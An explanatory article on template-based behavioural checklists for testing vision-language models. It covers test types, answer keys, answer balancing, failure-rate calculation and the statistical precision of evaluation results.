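# Template-based checklists for testing vision-language models

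## What is a behavioural checklist, and why use one when accuracy is already measured?

A behavioural checklist is a set of small, simple tests for an AI model, grouped by the ability each one targets. For a model that answers questions about charts, one group might test only the colours of the bars and another only the sum of two values. The tester writes question patterns with blank slots, fills the slots to make many questions with known answers, and reports the model's error rate for each pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for language models under the name CheckList, taking its main ideas from software testing. Other researchers have since applied it to vision-language models.

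A vision-language model takes an image and a text and returns either text or a score for how well the two match. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) lists answering questions about pictures, matching captions to images and multimodal search among its uses. In the common design described in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), an image encoder converts the picture into a series of numerical vectors, and the model writes its answer from those vectors and the words of the question. Some models, such as CLIP, return only a score. CLIP encodes the image and the sentence separately and uses the similarity of the two encodings as the match score.

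### Held-out accuracy

Researchers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of questions it answers correctly on test examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training data. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned 80% of the articles to a training set, 10% to a development set (for comparing versions of a model during development) and 10% to a test set.

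*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes this number as an estimate of how well the model would do, on average, on new examples from the same population. The estimate holds if the test data played no part in building the model, the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. A broader conclusion, such as that a model "understands charts", needs a further argument that the dataset adequately represents that ability. It has also become harder to check that the test data are new to the model, because current models train on huge crawls of the web and evaluators do not know what was in them, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

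### Two complaints about accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that held-out accuracy is a useful indicator. One of their objections was that test data often contain the same biases as the training data, so the score may overstate how well the model will do in real use. A random split makes this hard to avoid, because any quirk in how people collected the data ends up in both the training and test sets.

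People wrote the questions for the widely used VQA dataset while looking at the photographs, so they mostly asked about things that were in them. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image scored 87%. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A model that learns these patterns in training will benefit from them just as much on the test set. Where they could, Goyal and colleagues paired each question with a second, similar photograph for which the answer was different, so that a model that ignores the image gets at least one of the pair wrong.

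The problem is not limited to that dataset and has persisted since. *MMGist* (2026) describes a trial in which models given only the text of benchmark questions still answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some of those correct answers were presumably guesses, since both benchmarks rely heavily on multiple choice. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that over 15% of items can be answered without any image, and it separates lucky answers from those suggested by the wording of the question. For example, asking what is unusual about the colour of the rose in a picture hints that the rose is not red.

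Ribeiro and colleagues also objected to relying on a single number, because a developer who sees only an overall score has trouble working out where the model fails and how to fix it. Suppose two in every hundred test questions contain a negation. A model that ignores the word "not" could get both wrong and everything else right, and still score 98%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same complaint about vision-language models in *VL-CheckList*. A task such as answering questions about a photograph draws on many entangled abilities, so if a model does well at that and badly at finding images to match a text, the two scores are little help in deciding what to improve.

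A checklist tries to address biased data by using test questions that don't come from the same collection process, and uninformative averages by reporting separate scores. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed theirs as an addition to benchmarks, not a replacement.

### From software testing to capabilities

Software engineers have long used black-box testing, also called behavioural testing, in which they give a program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with what it is supposed to do, without looking at the code. This approach suits neural networks well because a tester needs neither the training data nor the internal structure, and can run the same tests on several companies' models to compare them. Much current testing of vision-language models works this way. Duan and colleagues, for instance, included two commercial models that they could reach only through a paid interface.

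The analogy with software has a gap, though. Engineers usually test a program component by component, and a modern language model has no negation component that someone could take out and try. CheckList puts capabilities in the place of components. A capability is one ability that the task needs, whatever happens inside the model to produce it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested ten for language:

- vocabulary, including parts of speech
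- taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and the like)
- robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes
- named entities, such as people and places
- fairness
- the order of events in time
- negation
- coreference (who "he" or "she" refers to)
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
- logic

They meant the list as a starting point and expected users to add capabilities specific to their task. Models that handle images need some capabilities the list doesn't include, such as naming a colour or telling a bar chart from a line chart.

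### The three test types

CheckList prompts the tester to try three types of test for each capability. Ribeiro and colleagues' running example is sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple cases with known answers that checks one behaviour. It is modelled on the unit test, which programmers use to check one small piece of code. For text, a case might be the sentence "The food is not poor", which a sentiment model should label positive or neutral. For images, *Enhancing Question Answering on Charts Through Effective Pre-training Tasks* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed models a chart and asked whether it contained an orange bar. The cases are deliberately easy, because a model that handles complicated inputs but fails on simple ones has probably learned a shortcut for the complicated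 ones.

In an **invariance test**, the tester changes the input in a way that should leave the answer the same. If a traveller's message to an airline mentions San Jose and the tester changes it to Denver, the predicted sentiment should not change. In *CARETS*, Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022) applied the idea to questions about photographs. They asked "Is the black vehicle a van or a truck?" and then asked again with "a truck or a van". They also changed the pictures, for example by blurring everything except the object the question was about. A model can pass such a test and still be wrong, because the test only checks whether its two answers match.

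A **directional expectation test** makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to the end of messages to airlines and required that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. An unchanged prediction also passes. *CARETS* uses a stricter version with photographs. If the answer to "Are there any apples in this picture?" is yes, the answer to "Are there no apples in this picture?" has to be no. If a model returns only a match score, the tester can change the caption instead. For a picture of a red apple on a table, a caption about a green apple should score lower than the true one.

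Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. A program that computes sines should return the same value for *x* and for π − *x*, and a tester can check this without knowing the value. Likewise, Ribeiro and colleagues could run these tests on unlabelled airline messages. The technique needs more care when a model takes both an image and a text. Duan and colleagues observe that the right answer depends on how the two relate, so rewording a question can change its meaning, and two edits that are harmless separately can change the right answer when combined. A tester who counts every changed output as an error will therefore count some correct responses as errors.

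Capabilities form the rows of a table and test types form the columns, and the tester works through it cell by cell. The table below arranges a sample of Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment tests this way. A cell is blank where the sample has no test. Some pairings do not make sense for a given task, and a cell can hold several tests.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
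|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Short sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives | Swap one neutral word for another | Add a negative phrase; sentiment must not rise |
| Robustness | | Swap two neighbouring letters | |
| Named entities | | Replace one place name with another | |
| Time | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" should be positive | | |
| Negation | "This aircraft is not private" should be neutral | | |

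### Templates, test cases and failure rates

A few sentences would be a poor test of negation, because a model may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I". CheckList therefore generates cases in bulk from templates. A template is a sentence or question with slots, which the tester fills from lists or, for images, from data about the image. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' templates is "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") produce twelve sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", and longer lists quickly produce hundreds.

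Each filled-in template is a test case, which consists of an input and the behaviour expected of the model. In a minimum functionality test, the expected behaviour is a particular answer, called the answer key. Here the key is "negative" for all twelve sentences because of how the tester built them. For charts, a program can usually compute the key from the chart's data. Gupta and colleagues, for example, include a question about the sum of the wasting percentages (wasting is low weight for height) for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. The key is 35.6, which comes from adding two entries in the data.

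The failure rate is the share of a template's test cases on which the model does not behave as expected, and the pass rate is the remainder. Google's commercial sentiment model, as Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in late 2019, had a failure rate of 76.4% on their negation template. That figure describes one behaviour of one model. The model's error rate on the texts its customers sent could have been very different, since few of those texts would have looked like the template.

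Researchers first applied the method to photographs in 2022. Jimenez and colleagues filled nearly 200 question templates from scene graphs (structured lists of the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations), and Zhao and colleagues altered captions to see whether models' scores for how well caption and image matched would fall. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues extended the method to charts, using 33 templates and 400 charts from the website Our World in Data.

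### Extractive and abstractive answers

Checklists for charts also borrow the distinction between extractive and abstractive question answering from research on text, though its meaning has changed. In extractive question answering on text, the answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. For example, a passage in SQuAD states that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that spans are easier to evaluate than free-form answers. Abstractive question answering requires the model to put the answer in its own words, and *Unified Question Answering in Slovene* (2022) adds that the model may have to link information from several sentences. *UnifiedQA* (2020) lists both among four common formats, alongside multiple choice and yes/no.

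Chart researchers use "extractive" more loosely. Gupta and colleagues apply it to datasets where the model finds the answer by combining entries from the chart. The sum of 35.6 counts as extractive in this sense, even though that number does not appear in the chart. Their example of an abstractive dataset is OpenCQA (Kantharaj, Do and colleagues, 2022). One of its questions asks for a comparison of Democrats' and Republicans' views on providing health care. The reference answer is a full sentence: 83% of Democrats say that high-quality, affordable care for all should be a top priority, compared with 48% of Republicans.

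Kantharaj and colleagues use "extractive answer" for wording taken from the written summary that accompanies a chart, which is close to the original sense of "extractive". Other chart research avoids the word. *Transformers Utilization in Chart Understanding* (2024) divides questions into "factoid" ones, with concise and objective answers, and "open-ended" ones. Gupta and colleagues designed their checklist for questions with short, objective answers. A program can compare a number or a colour name directly with an answer key, whereas an explanation of what a chart shows has many acceptable wordings.

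## How is a templated checklist built?

Building a checklist takes roughly six steps. The tester chooses the capabilities to test, writes templates for each one, fills the slots, works out the answer key, discards malformed cases and has people check a sample of the rest. Most of the effort in a text checklist goes into the templates and word lists. The answer key is harder to work out for images because the tester needs reliable data about what each picture shows.

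### Capabilities and templates

The capabilities to test depend on the task. For charts, Gupta and colleagues used three groups of templates, which cover the chart's structure and appearance, reading off names and values, and arithmetic on the values.

The answer key must be correct for every sentence a template can produce. For Ribeiro and colleagues' template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", the key is always "negative". But if someone adds "can't help but" to the list of negations, the template can produce "I can't help but love the food", which is positive, and the test will count a correct answer as a failure.

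A tester can also write a program that alters existing sentences, such as by swapping place names. Ribeiro and colleagues write that creating test cases from scratch suits phenomena that are rare in the existing data or mixed up with others, but takes creativity and tends to cover few cases. They add that programs that alter sentences are harder to write but produce many cases at once.

### Filling the slots

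CheckList fills a template with every combination of entries from its lists (their Cartesian product). Lists of 10 negations, 20 verbs and 50 things give 10,000 sentences, and one more negation adds another 1,000.

Thinking of 20 suitable verbs is tedious, so the CheckList software gets suggestions from a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words in a sentence. For "I really {mask} the flight", the model RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", among others. The tester then sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, because "regret" in the positive list would reverse the meaning of the sentence. The lists can be reused in other templates. For "This is a good {mask}", the suggestions are nouns that need no sorting. The software can also combine the model's suggestions with WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find synonyms that fit a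 particular sentence. It includes ready-made lists of names, cities and countries, and of adjectives for nationality, religion, gender and sexuality.

With images, the tester has to pair each question with a picture, and many pairings make no sense. "What is the value for Brazil?" has no answer if Brazil isn't in the chart. For a question like this, a program fills the slot from the data for that image. A few templates can still produce many questions. The balanced version of *AGQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about videos, has 3.9 million questions built from 28 templates.

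### Where the answer key comes from

If a program drew a chart from a table of numbers, the same table can supply the answers to questions about the chart. Gupta and colleagues used only one of the ChartQA dataset's four chart sources, Our World in Data, because software for redrawing its charts was available. With it, they could sort the bars or add an extra one and still know the right answer. They could not alter charts from the other three sources this way.

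But the drawing may not match the table. *ChartNet* (2026), a dataset of about a million charts, has a quality check for such faults, including missing bars or lines, cut-off labels, legend colours that look the same and overlapping elements that are hard to read. If a bar is in the table but missing from the picture, a model that correctly reports no such bar will fail the test.

The table may also be more precise than the chart. It may give a value as 23.7 when someone looking at an unlabelled bar can only tell that it is about 24. In *Chartography* (2026), a set of 100 questions about professional charts, the answer key handles quantities that have to be estimated by eye by giving a range that a professional could reasonably read from the chart. A table of values doesn't contain colours, so the tester has to take them from the drawing instructions and decide, for example, whether teal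 counts as blue, green or both.

For photographs and videos, a scene graph can serve as the data table. If the graph lists a cup, its colour and the table it stands on, a program can generate the question "What colour is the cup on the table?" and look up the answer. But a person or a model has to make the graph, and may make mistakes. Many of the graphs behind *AGQA* lacked objects, actions or relations that were in the video, and others had wrong or inconsistent labels. *AGQA* leaves out questions such as "What were they doing to the phone?" because the graphs often omitted other relevant relations.

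Small error rates add up when a question depends on several entries. In a check of the graphs constructed in *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026), 94.5% of the nodes (objects) and 92.9% of the edges (relations) were correct. A question about how two objects relate uses two nodes and an edge, so if errors are independent, all three will be right only about 83% of the time (0.945 × 0.945 × 0.929).

Even a plain list of the objects in each image can produce a wrong answer key. POPE is a widely used test of whether models report objects that aren't there. Its template is "Is there a {object} in the image?", and its key comes from COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators were meant to mark every object from 80 categories. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs in the test. They found more objects wrongly marked as present than objects the annotators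 had overlooked. Of the "yes" answers in the key, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, for example, and the ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear is a bear.

These errors changed the ranking of the models. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B had the best average score of 17 models on a measure that combines false "yes" and false "no" answers. It came tenth after the labels were corrected and ambiguous cases removed. In the version of the test that picks absent objects at random, its count of false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111 after the correction, because many of its wrong answers had matched wrong labels.

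Altering one word of a true caption, as with the red and green apples, requires no detailed data about the image, but the altered caption is often nonsense. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found "Sheep is hardwood" and "Empty zebras" among the altered captions in VL-CheckList. They also used two text-only models to choose between captions without the image, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. On nine of ten tasks from existing benchmarks, these models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. A high score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the caption with the image.

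An altered caption can also remain true. If a caption describes a man and a child on a sofa, it may still be correct after "child" is changed to "girl". Hsieh and colleagues had people remove such cases. They asked ChatGPT to write the alterations so that the sentences would be more natural. They then selected cases so that the altered caption looked more plausible or grammatical than the true one as often as the reverse. After this, both text-only models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. This kind of test handles negation badly because a model could spot the false caption from the word "no" or "not" alone, so Hsieh and colleagues left out captions altered by adding those words.

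### Balancing the answers

Suppose a tester writes the template "Is there a {COLOUR} bar in the chart?", lists eight colours and has 400 charts. Asking about every colour for every chart gives 8 × 400 = 3,200 cases. If each chart uses two of the eight colours, the right answer is "yes" in 800 cases and "no" in the other 2,400. A model that ignores the charts and always answers "no" fails only 25% of the cases.

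The simplest fix is to keep the 800 "yes" cases and choose 800 of the "no" cases, for instance by using two absent colours per chart. A model that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", then fails half the time.

This still leaves a shortcut if some colours are more common than others. If blue appears in 300 of the charts and pink in ten, a model that always answers "yes" to blue and "no" to pink will be right about most of those charts without looking. To prevent this, the tester has to balance the answers for each colour separately, keeping 100 cases of each answer for blue and ten of each for pink. That leaves only twenty cases for pink, so a tester who can redraw the charts would do better to recolour some bars pink.

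Questions with more than two possible answers need balancing as well. Before *AGQA* was balanced, the answer to 64% of its questions beginning "What were they lying on?" was "bed".

The tester's choice of which "no" cases to keep also affects how hard the checklist is. POPE has three questions per photograph with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no", and its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects. On the original labels, with the same template and photographs, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" for 4% of absent objects picked at random, 15% of those most common across the photographs, and 24% of those that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. In the colour example, asking about orange when the chart has a red bar would probably be harder than asking about green.

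### Discarding bad cases and checking a sample

A program can easily catch some faults. Filling the colour template with "orange" gives "a orange bar", so the program needs a rule for choosing between "a" and "an". Other questions have no answer, or more than one, as when two bars tie for the highest value.

Automatic checks can remove much of what a pipeline produces. *ChartPoint* (2025) describes a pipeline that makes training questions about charts, starting from 66,840 sampled items. The pass rate was 96% for checking the questions and answers against the chart's data, 76% for checking the edited drawing code and 51% for running that code to produce a chart. A last check discarded charts in which text-recognition software could not find a special marker or found it more than once, leaving 19,200 charts. Discarding charts this way can make a test easier, since the software presumably fails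 more often on crowded charts.

People then need to check some of the remaining cases, because a program can't tell that parsley is not broccoli. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong, the true share of faulty cases could still be about 3%, since a set with that many faults would produce a clean sample roughly one time in 20. Sampling each template and each answer separately also helps. In POPE, pooling the two answers would have given an error rate of about 5.5% and hidden that wrong answer keys were five times as common for "yes" questions as for "no" questions.

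### Do the capability list and templates help testers?

Ribeiro and colleagues ran a user study with 18 people who had at least intermediate experience of language technology, eight from industry and ten from universities. Each participant had two hours, including instructions, to test a model that decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates. A third of the participants had no guidance, a third received short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third received those descriptions along with the template and word-suggestion tools. All participants wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. In the table, a test counts as finding a bug if its author rated the failure at least 3, meaning "worth investigating and fixing".

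| Average per participant | No guidance | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain in bugs came with the list of capabilities. Templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, and with six people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Ribeiro and colleagues still think variety helped. They report that people without templates often tested the right concept, such as negation, but missed the bug because they tried too few examples. Participants rated the bugs' severity themselves, but a newcomer who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals.

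### Who decides what to test?

If a list of capabilities makes this much difference, anything missing from it may go untested. Ribeiro and colleagues saw how much the tests depend on who takes part when they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team came up with roughly 30 tests. Many overlapped with the researchers' own, but some were new, including tests of hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied negation such as "I wish it was good". The session revealed many previously unknown bugs in a model the team had already tested extensively.

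In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to automate this step. They argue that writing tests by hand is slow, and that people tend to notice prominent objects and overlook subtle details. In their system, a vision-language model called the questioner generates questions about a photograph, normally two, and the target model answers them. A larger model, the verifier, checks whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone, can't be answered without the image and has one unambiguous answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the questioner more likely to produce the kinds of question that earned a high reward, while the target model stays fixed.

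Leaving out two scaling constants, the reward for a question is

*R* = *D* × *V* × (1 − *C*) − (1 − *V*)

where *V* is 1 if the question is valid and 0 if not, and *C* is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 if not. An invalid question therefore costs the questioner a point, and a valid one that the target gets right earns nothing. If the target gets a valid question wrong, the reward is *D*, a score for diversity. *D* is higher if the question differs in meaning from those the target has already failed on the same image. It also includes the term 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of recorded questions that begin with the same two words. If nine of them already begin with "How many", another one earns only a tenth of a point from this term.

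The main experiment used 1,000 photographs from COCO and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B as both questioner and target. Before the questioner was trained, the target failed 32% of its valid questions. Afterwards the target failed 48%, or 51% if the questioner was first trained on questions from existing benchmarks. Jain and colleagues also used language models to sort the questions by the skills they require. The questions covered 131 skills after training, up from 87.

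The abstract reports 36 new failure modes, meaning skills such as threat assessment and path tracking that appeared in the trained questioner's questions but not in those of the other methods. A revised version of the paper drops this figure and reports 11 such skills. It counts 126 skills in total for the trained questioner and 109 for the untrained one. The number of new skills depends on how language models name, merge and split them and on which other methods are compared, so it is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the target model has.

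There is also no computed answer key. Training relies on the verifier's judgements instead, and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the final scoring. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on 80% of judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% of those about whether the target had failed. The human study supported the ranking of the methods, but any single reported failure needs checking because of this disagreement.

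A system rewarded for finding failures may also keep returning to one weakness. When Jain and colleagues removed both diversity terms from the reward, the failure rate rose to 67%, but the questioner relied on a narrow set of question types such as "How many...". A higher failure rate is therefore not always better here, and none of these rates measures how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

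Wrong answers to many of the questions are also hard to interpret. One question asks for a traffic light that is immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model could fail by missing the sign, confusing left with right or failing to apply both conditions. CheckList's simple cases are meant to separate such causes.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, trained a similar questioner but rewarded it when the target's answer differed in meaning from the answer of a group of other models. This questioner can alter the image as well as write the question. Across 20,000 attempts, 91.1% of its cases exposed an error in the 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma2, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the reference answers, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The search found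 more than 20 types of failure, including some that few people would have thought to look for. On difficult images, the 28-billion-parameter version was worse than the 3-billion-parameter version at counting and recognising colours.

The method assumes that the other models are right when they agree, so it will tend to miss errors that all the models share. Liu and colleagues also report that their image generator struggles with dense text and complex diagrams, which makes the image-altering half of the method poorly suited to charts. Handwritten templates have their most dependable answer key for charts drawn from a table.

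A trained questioner is probably most useful for suggesting what to put on the checklist. Jain and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter target model failed on questions involving negation more than 55% of the time, while a newer 8-billion-parameter model failed less than 8% of the time. A tester could then write a template for negation, fill it with objects from a scene graph, and measure both models on the same balanced set of questions.

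## How is a failure rate computed, and what does an average leave out?

Scoring starts with a pass-or-fail decision about each test case. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, write this decision as an expectation function, *b*. It takes the model's outputs for all the inputs in a test case and returns 1 if the model behaved as expected and 0 if it did not. The failure rate of a template with *n* test cases is the share of zeros:

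failure rate = [(1 − *b*₁) + (1 − *b*₂) + … + (1 − *b*ₙ)] / *n*

If *b* is 0 for 27 of a template's 60 cases, the failure rate is 27/60, or 45%. For a minimum functionality test, *b* is 1 if the model's answer matches the answer key. The other two test types can compare an original input with several altered versions. For an invariance test, *b* is 1 if the answer is the same for all of them. For a directional expectation test, *b* is 1 if the output for each altered version meets the stated expectation.

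Because every altered version has to pass, adding versions can raise the failure rate. If each alteration has an independent 5% chance of changing the model's answer, an invariance case fails 5% of the time with one altered version and about 40% of the time with ten.

### How a threshold moves the rate

Some models return a probability with each answer, and the tester has to decide how large a change matters. Ribeiro and colleagues count an invariance failure only if the prediction changes and its probability shifts by more than 0.1. This excludes cases where the model gave two answers nearly equal probability and a small shift changed the prediction.

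The invented results below are for a sentiment model that labels a message positive if it assigns that label a probability of at least 0.5. The tester replaces the city mentioned in each message with another city.

| Message | Probability before | Probability after | Label changes? | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.49 | yes | 0.03 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.45 | yes | 0.13 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | yes | 0.30 |
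| D | 0.95 | 0.70 | no | 0.25 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.89 | no | 0.01 |

Luz de Araujo and Roth's definition has no threshold, so messages A, B and C all fail and the failure rate is 60%. For the same model outputs, the rate is 40% under CheckList's rule and would be 20% with a threshold of 0.2.

Message D passes under all three rules because its label stays the same, even though the probability fell by 0.25. By contrast, in CheckList's directional tests for sentiment, a case fails if the tester adds a positive phrase and the sentiment score falls by more than 0.1, whether or not the label changes. Invariance and directional failure rates for the same model are therefore not directly comparable.

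When a vision-language model returns only text, the rule for matching its answer to the key sets the threshold between passing and failing. If the key is 35.6 and the tester accepts anything within 5%, answers from about 33.8 to 37.4 pass. Exact matching would fail almost all of those answers.

### Weighted and unweighted averages

Overall accuracy is one minus a weighted average of failure rates. If *w* is each question type's share of the test set and *f* is its failure rate, then

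accuracy = 1 − (*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … )

Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions about charts. The numbers are invented.

| Question type | Questions | Failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Adding values | 60 | 45% | 27 |
| Naming a colour | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| All | 1,000 | 8.3% | 83 |

The model's accuracy is 91.7%, although it gets nearly every colour question wrong. The unweighted mean of the three failure rates is (2 + 45 + 95)/3, or 47.3%.

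Both numbers are correct. The model has a 91.7% chance of correctly answering a question chosen at random from this test set. It has a 47.3% chance of failing if someone first picks one of the three question types at random and then picks a random question of that type. If the model answered every colour question correctly, accuracy would rise only to 95.5%, while the unweighted mean failure rate would drop to 15.7%.

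The unweighted mean has its own weakness because it depends on how the tester divides up the templates. If the tester replaced the colour template with five narrower ones, each failing 95% of the time, the mean across all seven templates would be 74.6%, even though the model would be no worse. Luz de Araujo and Roth use an unweighted mean of pass rates to compare models, but also report the rate for each behaviour.

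Users will see a different failure rate from either average, because they ask their own mix of questions. If half of their questions were lookups, 40% were sums and 10% were about colours, the failure rate would be 28.5%. That figure holds only if their sums are as hard as the tester's and their charts are as easy to read. To measure the rate in use, a developer has to sample users' real questions and check the model's answers.

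Sorting an ordinary test set by capability doesn't remove the problem either. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. The model was 91.5% accurate on the validation sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The 91.5% is an average over whatever kinds of negation the reviewers used, and in some reviews the negation probably doesn't affect the sentiment.

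### What would guessing score?

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would fail. On a balanced yes/no template, guessing fails about 50% of the time. If the question is "What colour is the bar for Brazil?" and eight colours are equally common, guessing fails 87.5% of the time.

The meaning of the 95% failure rate in the invented example therefore depends on how many answers are possible. With eight possible colours, a guessing model would get at least 38 of 40 questions wrong about 11% of the time, so the result is consistent with a model that can't tell colours apart. On a balanced yes/no template, a guessing model would do that badly in fewer than one in a billion 40-question tests.

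A failure rate far above 50% on a balanced yes/no template needs an explanation other than guessing, because the model's answers tend to be the opposite of the right ones. For example, a model that overlooks the word "no" in "Are there no apples in this picture?" will give the wrong answer almost every time. The test may also be at fault, for example if its answer key is reversed.

Rates below 50% can include guessing too. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions on a balanced yes/no template correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest, its failure rate is (1 − *k*)/2. A failure rate of 20% then means it answers only 60% of the questions without guessing. If the possible answers were eight equally common colours, the same 20% would mean about 77%. An unweighted mean over both kinds of template counts these two rates as equal.

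A model with a failure rate near 50% may be consistently biased rather than guessing. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model nearly always chose the man, so it failed 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor and 3.2% of the time when the man was. Pooling equal numbers of both cases would give a failure rate of about 46%, which looks like random guessing between two names.

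A model that answers "yes" to every question has a failure rate of zero on invariance tests, but it fails every directional test case in which the answer should change between "yes" and "no". To catch models that are consistent but wrong, Jimenez and colleagues also report comprehensive accuracy, the share of question groups in which the model gets every answer right.

### How precise is the rate for one template?

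With a different sample of charts, the failure rate would have come out slightly different. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by treating the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error measures how far the observed rate typically lies from the rate in that pool. For a failure rate *f* on *n* independent cases,

standard error = √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

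and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below *f* to 1.96 above it. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the pool's true rate.

In the invented example, the interval is 1.1% to 2.9% for lookups and roughly 32% to 58% for sums, which have only 60 questions. For colours, the formula gives an impossible upper limit of about 102%, because it works poorly for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 83.5% to 98.6% for colours.

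The interval accounts only for sampling error within the template. It doesn't account for other wordings of the question or charts unlike those in the pool. If a template can produce only twelve sentences and the tester has run all twelve, no sampling error remains for that template.

Measuring very rare failures takes very large samples. A tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one case in 1,000. For one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied this problem using templates based on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Their method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than sampling a template's possible cases uniformly. They found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks could have substantially different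 failure rates on the templates.

Comparing two models takes less data if both answer the same cases. Suppose one fails 45% of 400 cases and the other fails 40%, a difference of 5 percentage points. Treating the results as unrelated gives a margin of error of 6.8 points either way, so there may be no real difference. But the models probably fail many of the same cases. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired results cuts the margin to 4.8 points, slightly less than the observed difference.

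Detecting a small difference between models takes many test cases. In one of Miller's worked examples, an evaluation needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Many templates have far fewer cases, so a gap of a few points between two models on one template is weak evidence that either is better.

### Many questions about one image

The calculations so far assume that the cases are independent, but questions about the same chart are not. If a model misreads the legend, it will probably get more than one of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how much the scores within a group (a cluster) vary together.

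When all clusters are the same size, the correction is simple. With *m* questions per image and a correlation of *ρ* between the scores of any two questions about the same image, the squared standard error grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If a test has 400 charts with ten questions each, and results for questions about the same chart have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 4,000 cases then provide as much information as about 727 independent ones. At a failure rate of 45%, the margin of error grows from 1.5 percentage points to 3.6.

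Writing more questions about the same charts barely helps. With 100 questions per chart, the tester would have 40,000 cases, equivalent to about 792 independent ones. Doubling the number of charts to 800 and keeping ten questions per chart would give 8,000 cases, equivalent to about 1,455 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and real values vary. Miller compared the two calculations using results from Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which asks each of its 250 maths problems in ten versions, mostly translations, the ratio was 1.88, implying a correlation of about 0.28. A tester can calculate the correction from the checklist's own results instead of assuming a correlation.

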